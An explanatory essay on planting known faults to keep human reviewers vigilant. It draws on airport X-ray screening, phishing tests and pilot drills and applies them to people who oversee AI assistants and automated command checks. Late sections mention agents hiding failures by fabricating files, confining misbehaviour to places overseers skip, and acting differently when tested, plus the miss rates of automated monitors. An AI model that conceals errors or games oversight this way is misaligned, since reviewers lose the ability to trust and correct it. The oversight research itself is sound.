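Reece's own experiment suggests that extra signals can help even without any difference in feedback. Thirty students watched white lines flash up for an hour and pressed a button when a line was slightly longer than usual. One group saw four of these signals every quarter of an hour, and their detection declined over the session. A second group saw more real signals in the second half. The third group saw four throughout, but also a few even longer lines, which they had to recognise and ignore. Detection did not decline in either of these last two groups. Each group had only ten students, so the result needs support from other studies.

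A later experiment with 82 university students varied both the artificial signals and the feedback. Real signals made up 2% of the items and artificial ones 8%. Artificial signals identical to the real ones significantly affected how many real signals the students detected, whereas feedback significantly affected how many false alarms they raised. The gain in detection therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on feedback, though feedback may help people judge when to object.

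It is less clear why feedback works. Diaz and Hancock, in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, point out that it could inform people or simply motivate them. Planted faults might help even when they look little like real ones if feedback mainly motivates people, but the resemblance matters a great deal if it mainly informs them.

### How airports plant weapons

Airports have planted far more faults in live work than any laboratory, using a method called threat image projection (TIP). TIP software picks an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library and merges it with the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually at a random position. It adjusts the colours to allow for whatever the item overlaps.

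The screener presses a button if the bag seems to contain a threat. A message immediately shows whether the software had planted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image, since the passenger may have packed something dangerous too. If it hadn't, staff inspect the bag by hand or test it for explosives. Screeners who don't respond to a planted image in time also get a message saying they missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The software records every planted image as a hit or a miss. Airports typically plant images in 1–4% of bags.

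One of TIP's two purposes is to measure how well screeners detect threats. Orrd (2000), in *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, reports that the US aviation regulator had planned to use screeners' scores to help set performance standards. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise people for their scores.

The other purpose is to keep screeners alert by showing them threats more often and giving them feedback that ordinary work hardly ever provides. Planted threats could measure screeners' performance accurately without keeping them alert.

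### How good are the scores?

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck, such as being shown harder images.

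They split each screener's results into two comparable halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many images. The table shows how many each screener needed in a half-year. The last column gives the number of bags a screener would have to inspect to encounter the average number of planted images, given that this airport planted them in 2.9% of bags.

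| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year | Average over four years | Bags inspected to reach the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 | about 4,300 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 | about 7,400 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 | about 16,600 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, more than four-fifths of the screeners had seen too few images for a reliability of 0.8.

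The scores became less reliable as screeners improved. As the average hit rate approached 90%, scores bunched together near the top, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones and to identify who needed help.

To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners detected real objects, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier, smaller study by other researchers found a moderate correlation between TIP scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

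It also shows that hit rates were higher on planted images than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of planted weapons will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. TIP scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many weapons get through.

They also leave out false alarms. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity or criterion.

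### Do planted images keep screeners alert?

There is little evidence that TIP improves the detection of real threats. At the European airport, the hit rate on planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues explain that experience, training, better recruitment or growing familiarity with the planted images could have caused the rise. Every screener in the study worked with TIP, so there was no comparison group.

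A proper trial would switch TIP off for a random half of the screeners and give everyone covert tests with real objects. It would need about 950 covert tests in each group to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement in the detection rate from 79% to 84%. This airport's four-year analysis had 1,184 in total. An airport would also have to accept the risk that screeners without TIP would miss more weapons.

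Studies of how long screeners can work without a break give some indirect evidence. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in one bag in eight. Although they knew the proportion in advance, they took about 20 minutes to adjust to it, becoming more willing to report a threat when threats were common and less willing when they were rare. Encountering threats apparently affects people more than being told how common they are, which is an argument for planting faults.

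The usual formula for sensitivity, d′, may be misleading in this kind of work. By that formula, screeners in the same experiment seemed better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones when threats were rare, although they were also working faster. Buser thinks this is implausible. The formula assumes that suspicion varies equally for both kinds of bag, but it probably varies more for bags with threats. A measure that allowed for this gave a more sensible result, in which the main change was in the criterion.

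In a four-month field study, also in Buser's thesis, 22 airport screeners could inspect bags for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. They looked at about 250,000 X-rays, including more than 6,000 with planted images. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they worked fast. They also sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on, and spent less time on each. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez found that the hit rate dropped by two percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes, again only when screeners worked quickly.

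All these field screeners encountered planted images throughout, so TIP doesn't fully protect people under time pressure, though their performance might have fallen further without it. Even with images planted in 3% of bags, threats are still rare enough for a prevalence effect.

The timing of planted targets may matter less than expected. The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research centre, found that planting targets in spaced bursts works as well as inserting them at random, which agrees with the results of Becker and colleagues' letter searches. An employer who mainly wants to keep people alert could therefore plant faults in short, separate sessions, as in the burst-and-feedback retraining of airport screeners. But people who know that a test session has begun will probably look harder than usual, so these sessions would be a poor measure of everyday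 attention.

### When the planted image gives itself away

Random placement can produce odd images, such as a bomb that passes through the heel of a shoe or lies at an angle when everything around it is flat. Other images are technically convincing but show something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their airport. They judged that 24% had a visible flaw in placement or alignment, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had at least one of these problems.

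Most of the problems were in trays of loose items such as shoes, jackets and wallets. About 65% of the images planted in these trays looked wrong in some way, compared with 8% of those planted in bags.

Screeners might therefore be learning to spot bad editing instead of weapons. The same researchers tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), using the 600 images with and without the planted items. Another 83 screeners from a large European airport inspected them as they would at work. An item that penetrated another object was no easier to find, perhaps because people notice this only after finding the item. Poor alignment made items easier to find, lowering the miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points in affected images. But only about one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate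 by 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Easy bags distorted the scores much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images planted in uncluttered baggage, the detection rate was about ten points lower. TIP puts weapons into bags more or less at random, whereas a smuggler can choose a crowded bag and hide the weapon under something dense. Most of the evidence on automation concerns unintended errors, but airport screeners are looking for things that people have deliberately hidden. The airport results suggest that even perfectly realistic planted faults will overstate detection if nobody has tried to hide them well.

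The researchers recommend planting more images in moderately cluttered bags, which would make the test harder and the flaws rarer. Airports could also prepare complete pictures of bags with threats inside and check them beforehand. They could then include pictures of harmless bags too and measure false alarms. However, this works only where the screener can't see that the bag on the belt is different from the one on the screen.

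### Learning the library

Planted images can also become familiar. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 images showing about 250 items from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. The average screener saw 345 planted images per half-year. If the software drew evenly from both libraries, that screener would see each item about 1.4 times a year and get feedback each time.

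Over several years, a screener could learn to recognise a particular gun without getting better at finding other guns. The volunteers who learned to find knives of one size but not another show how narrow such learning can be. Recognising familiar images might explain part of the rise in hit rates, though the airport's data can't separate this from a real gain in skill. Comparing hit rates on newly added images with those on old ones of similar difficulty would help separate the two. Hofer and Schwaninger had already recommended a large image library that represents the items screeners need to detect. Buser and colleagues add that airports should replace the easiest images first once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

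A more varied library also has a drawback, because it gives people more things to look for. Planting faults of a kind that never occurs in real work would divert attention from the faults that do. There is a hint of this in early vigilance research. In an experiment by Budin that Reece describes, a few artificial signals helped people keep up their performance, but a large number made the decline worse. People had to notice these signals and then ignore them, whereas screeners are supposed to report planted weapons, so the result may not apply to screening.

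Telling reviewers whether they have caught a planted fault can mislead them. A screener who reports a suspicious bag and learns that the software planted nothing in it should be more worried, because any threat in the bag must be real. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who have only met threats as planted images may conclude that the bag is safe. A programmer who has stopped many fake dangerous commands could make the same mistake on learning that the latest one wasn't a test. At airports, covert tests with real objects help prevent this mistake, because they show screeners that a bag can contain a threat even when the software has planted nothing.

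### Planted tests in the inbox

Many employers run a similar scheme against phishing emails, which criminals send to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. The employer sends harmless imitations, and anyone who falls for one sees a page of advice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this kind of training in a randomised trial at a large American healthcare organisation. They sent ten rounds of simulated phishing to more than 19,500 employees over eight months and assigned people to different kinds of training or to none.

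The training made very little difference. Across the various kinds, it lowered the rate at which employees fell for the simulated emails by less than two percentage points compared with no training. Most people spent very little time on the training pages. With some kinds of content, people who completed more sessions were more likely to fail later tests, but they had also fallen for more emails beforehand, so they may have been more vulnerable to begin with. Employees who had recently done the annual security course did no better than those who had done it longer ago.

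This trial is a much stronger test than any of the airport studies, and it shows that the advice added little. But the untrained group also received simulated emails, so the trial can't show whether the emails themselves made everyone more alert. It also measured responses to further simulations, not to real attacks.

The two schemes differ in ways that probably favour the airports. A screener's whole job is to look for threats, and they have to make a decision about every bag. An employee reads email to get other work done, and can pass a phishing test without noticing anything wrong, just by not opening the message. Screeners also get far more practice, with hundreds of planted images in six months compared with ten rounds of emails in eight months. And they get feedback after every planted image, including those they catch, whereas the phishing advice reached only people who had just failed,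 many of whom closed the page and went back to work.

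## What practice would suit people who supervise capable AI assistants?

An employer whose staff review an AI assistant's work can avoid two weaknesses of phishing training, because checking is already their job and the employer can discuss every planted fault with them, including those they catch. But no experiment so far has tried such a programme over months of AI review, so the design has to draw on research on luggage searches, cockpits and games. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have tried something similar, usually on another task, and "extrapolated" means a reasonable guess for AI review.

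| Choice | Tested | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Which faults | People get better at finding the kinds they practise on (letter searches, life-support simulation) | Use the assistant's own past errors, and cover every kind of output it produces |
| How often | Bursts of frequent faults with feedback reduce later misses within a session (simulated luggage) | Hold a short burst every week or two, and scatter a few faults through live work |
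| How predictably | Varied, unannounced failures prepare pilots better for a new combination of failures | Vary the kind, place and timing of faults |
| What feedback | When targets are rare, feedback makes people more reluctant to report them (coloured dots) | Discuss every planted fault, and name a check that would have exposed it |
| When to renew | An update that adds new errors makes users perform worse (box-sorting game) | Hold a new burst before each new model's first live week |

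### Choosing the faults

People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed, so the planted faults need to cover everything the assistant does. They should also resemble real faults. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task*, Paavola and Moore (2025) had people watch grey disks that kept fading and brightening, and report any that stayed faint too long. Half the participants also had to report a red circle that flashed now and then. This extra task reduced the prevalence effect, but only because people missed more of the common targets, while missing just as many of the rare ones.

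If absurd errors were planted, such as a paragraph in the wrong language, reviewers could likewise report them without getting any better at finding wrong figures. The evidence is mixed, though, since Reece's students did better with extra signals that they only had to recognise and ignore.

A new model makes some practice out of date, as Bansal and colleagues' players found after the disruptive update. An employer could keep a few hundred past items with known answers, run the new model on them, and pick out those that only the old model got right. Reviewers' habits are most likely to mislead them on these items, so the next burst of practice could use them. These items won't show how the new model fails on kinds of work that the old one never did.

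### Drills that don't follow a script

Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this prepares them by putting 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary of their 2013 study, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training. When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven's explanation is that everyone in an ordinary drill already knows what is coming, so pilots don't practise recognising an emergency. Recognising that something has gone wrong is also most of the job of overseeing an AI system.

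The study didn't compare kinds of training, so it can't show that more varied drills would have helped. PsyPost (2018) quotes the researcher Annemarie Landman, who calls skills from scripted practice "brittle" but adds that it still isn't very clear how to train pilots for surprises.

One option is unpredictable practice, which a simulator experiment in the Netherlands tested with twenty airline pilots. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs with engine or rudder failures in an unfamiliar light aircraft. The researchers told ten of them what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each kind of failure before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They faced the kinds of failure in mixed order, with changing wind and timing, and got the explanation after a first attempt.

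In the main test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots who had unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had scripted practice. Of the eight pilots in the scripted group who did not land on the runway, four lost control in the air.

This difference is very large, but it mainly concerns how pilots handled a failure. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the failures in the main test, but this comparison is weak because several pilots never named them. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings. Neither group had practised this, and they did about equally well. The tests came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last.

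The experiment suggests that people who review AI work should practise one principle in many settings. A reviewer could meet an unsupported assumption in a budget, then a contract, then a piece of code. The timing of planted faults should vary too, because if they always come on the same day, people will learn to be careful on that day.

### What eight planted faults a week can show

Suppose a reviewer checks 400 items a week, of which two (0.5%) are faulty. If the employer adds eight items with planted faults, the reviewer sees ten faulty items in 408, or about 2.5%.

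Planting eight scattered faults a week would raise the fault rate to 2.5%, five times the natural rate. This would probably help only a little, because people in the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner still missed many targets when 10% of items contained one. Reaching 10% would take about 42 planted faults a week. A burst of 40 items, 20 of them with faults, is an easier way to restore attention. The eight scattered faults are more useful for measuring the reviewer's performance.

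Eight faults don't measure the reviewer's hit rate very precisely. If the reviewer catches six of the eight, the hit rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 41–93%, so the reviewer might be missing more than half of such faults or hardly any. If the count after ten weeks is 56 of 80, the hit rate is 70% and the interval narrows to about 59–79%.

A manager who judged reviewers by their weekly scores would make many mistakes. Suppose each reviewer sees eight planted faults a week, and one catches 80% of them in the long run while another catches 60%. The weaker reviewer would score at least as well as the stronger one in about 27% of weeks. If anyone who caught four or fewer in a week had to retrain, the stronger reviewer would have to retrain about three times a year, and the weaker one would avoid retraining in 59% of weeks. Airport screeners needed an average of 214 planted images for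 a sufficiently reliable score, which would take about six months to reach at eight a week.

Pooling reviewers' results lets an employer measure the team's average hit rate faster than any one person's. Ten reviewers produce 80 results a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 70% to 80%, for example after a change to the display, the employer would need about 290 planted faults before the change and as many after it. A team of ten would get through each set in under four weeks, while one reviewer would need about 36 weeks.

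However, a team average of 70% could mean that everyone catches 70%, or that half the team catches 90% and the other half 50%. The interval is also too narrow if all ten people get the same eight faults, because one unusually hard fault then lowers all ten people's results.

Planted faults can also give a rough idea of how many real ones get through. If a reviewer who catches 70% of planted faults has found 14 real ones in ten weeks, there were probably about 20, and the reviewer missed about six. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. At airports the real ones were harder to find, so six is probably too low.

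### What planting costs

Eight extra items add 2% to the reviewer's workload. Preparing them takes more work, because a team of ten that never reuses a fault needs about 4,000 new items a year. An AI model could write many of them, but reviewers might learn to recognise its style, as airport screeners can sometimes recognise a badly placed image.

More practice with faults could also lead to more false alarms. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the other players who caught every threat had blocked every command. On average, players missed a third of the threats,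 although threats were common and players knew they were being tested. Making faults more frequent evidently doesn't help people much with commands they don't recognise as dangerous.

Whether extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. If practice raised the hit rate on real faults from 50% to 75% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the reviewer in the 400-item example would catch one more real fault every two weeks and raise about 16 more false alarms in the same time. At 15 minutes each, those false alarms would take four hours to settle. That time would be well spent if the extra fault would have deleted a customer database, but not if it was a misspelt heading.

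Planting faults also makes the assistant look worse than it is. Reviewers in the example would see errors five times as often as the assistant makes them, and might start to reject good work. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, distrust didn't fall again when the AI's advice improved. Telling reviewers afterwards which faults were planted and what the real error rate is should limit undue distrust, though that too is an extrapolation.

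A planted fault could also end up in the finished work. Airports' fake guns exist only on the screen, but a wrong figure planted in a real report stays there if the reviewer misses it. If each of ten reviewers misses two planted faults a week, about 1,000 a year will get past them. Even if a system then removed 999 of every 1,000, about one a year would still reach a customer. It is safer to plant faults in copies that are never sent out, as long as reviewers can't tell which items are copies.

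Deceiving staff also raises ethical questions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call "canaries", and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. But they warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If reviewers' pay depended on the share of planted faults they caught, they would have good reason to flag anything doubtful.

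An employer can avoid most of the deception by telling staff that faults will be planted, but not when. Airport screeners know that their software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans, and the tests still yield useful scores. It also seems fair to let staff know who will see their results. Punishing someone for a bad week would be unfair, partly because a week includes too few planted faults to distinguish a bad reviewer from an unlucky one.

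### Judging first, and taking turns

Instead of planting faults, an employer could have reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested this in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (2026) with 86 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. For some pairs, participants saw its answer with the photographs, and for others, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

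Accuracy was 93.2% when people answered first and about 92.3% when they saw the AI's answer from the start, not a significant difference. People who answered first usually kept their own answer when the AI then showed them a wrong one. But for about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to make them look again. In the end, people who answered first agreed with about 38% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 28% for those who saw its answer from the start.

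Answering before seeing the AI's answer may work better on tasks where people and the AI make different mistakes. It also takes time, and for some work it defeats the purpose of having an assistant. For example, a programmer would have to write the code before reading the agent's version.

People may also give up their first answer when an agent argues against it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 specialists in causal analysis a coding agent to help them evaluate a policy. For each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised their chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

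Neither option was wrong, so these specialists didn't fail to catch an error. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual view. Written justifications are also a poor way to check whether reviewers have thought for themselves, because 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when asked to justify their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

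Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, and rotating people between tasks or between working with and without AI. The flight simulation offers some indirect support, since people caught more failures after ten minutes of manual work in the middle of the job. People supervising coding agents might rotate after a set number of prompts rather than hours, because testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. However, someone who takes over halfway through a project may not know what the user originally asked for, and could miss actions that go beyond it.

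### Letting software choose what people see

Another model could check everything and send people only the doubtful cases. Anthropic ran its automated check for Claude Code on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers had faced. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers had stopped only six of the commands that the check let through.

These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The check did less well at first against synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, missing 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the check, it missed 7%. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

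If a filter like this flagged 89% of the faulty items and 2% of the sound ones, the reviewer would get about ten of the 400 weekly items, nearly two of them faulty. The fault rate among the items reviewed would rise from 0.5% to about 18%, which should reduce the prevalence effect more than eight planted faults would, without deceiving anyone.

But the filter would also let through about one real fault every four or five weeks, and the reviewer would never see it. The employer could have people check a random sample of the items that passed. Only about one in 1,800 of these would be faulty, so reviewers would have little reason to expect a fault, which would make planted faults especially useful.

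### Faults that nobody thought of

People can only plant faults they have seen or imagined, so a reviewer who catches 90% of planted faults might catch very few of a kind nobody has thought of. For example, varied practice with engines and rudders gave the pilots no clear advantage when the airspeed indicator failed. More capable assistants could make this problem worse. As developers remove the familiar errors, those that remain are more likely to be strange or subtle, and a collection of last year's mistakes will resemble them less.

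Most of the evidence on practice also concerns honest errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They argue that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could confine its misbehaviour to those places. Training could create a similar problem without any intention to deceive. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

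A system might also behave differently when it appears to be tested. Planted faults can't reveal this, because the employer adds them after the system has done its work, so they test only the reviewer. If the system made few errors during a trial period, reviewers could catch every planted fault and still be unprepared for what it did afterwards.

An employer could ask people outside the training team to hide faults as cleverly as they can, much as airports test screeners by sending people through security with prohibited items in their bags. It could also have experts examine a few randomly chosen items in depth, even if neither the AI nor the reviewer had found anything wrong. That might reveal kinds of error that nobody had listed. Both ideas are extrapolations, and neither would reliably expose a system that was better at hiding faults than people are at finding them.

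### Should people stop reviewing routine actions?

If people catch so few dangerous commands, perhaps they shouldn't review routine actions at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) presents automated review as a way to reduce approval fatigue. The case for automated review is strongest for actions that are frequent, easy to undo and easy for software to classify.

Anthropic also reports on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker than the one with the testers because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm.

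The main reply is that someone still has to judge the cases that the software can't settle. In Claude Code, the user has to approve actions manually again after the automated check has blocked three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These decisions will usually be harder than ordinary approvals, and users will have had less recent practice at making them. Mitchell and colleagues relate this to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

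They also consider the bolder claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. But people don't have to approve every command. They recommend, among other things, letting an agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it, and saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

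If software takes over the routine approvals, practice should focus on the cases it leaves to people. In a session, overseers could review actions that the automated check had blocked, along with the user's original request and the agent's recent steps, and decide whether to allow them. Some of these actions should be safe, because the check will sometimes block safe actions, and people who practise only on dangerous ones may learn to refuse everything.
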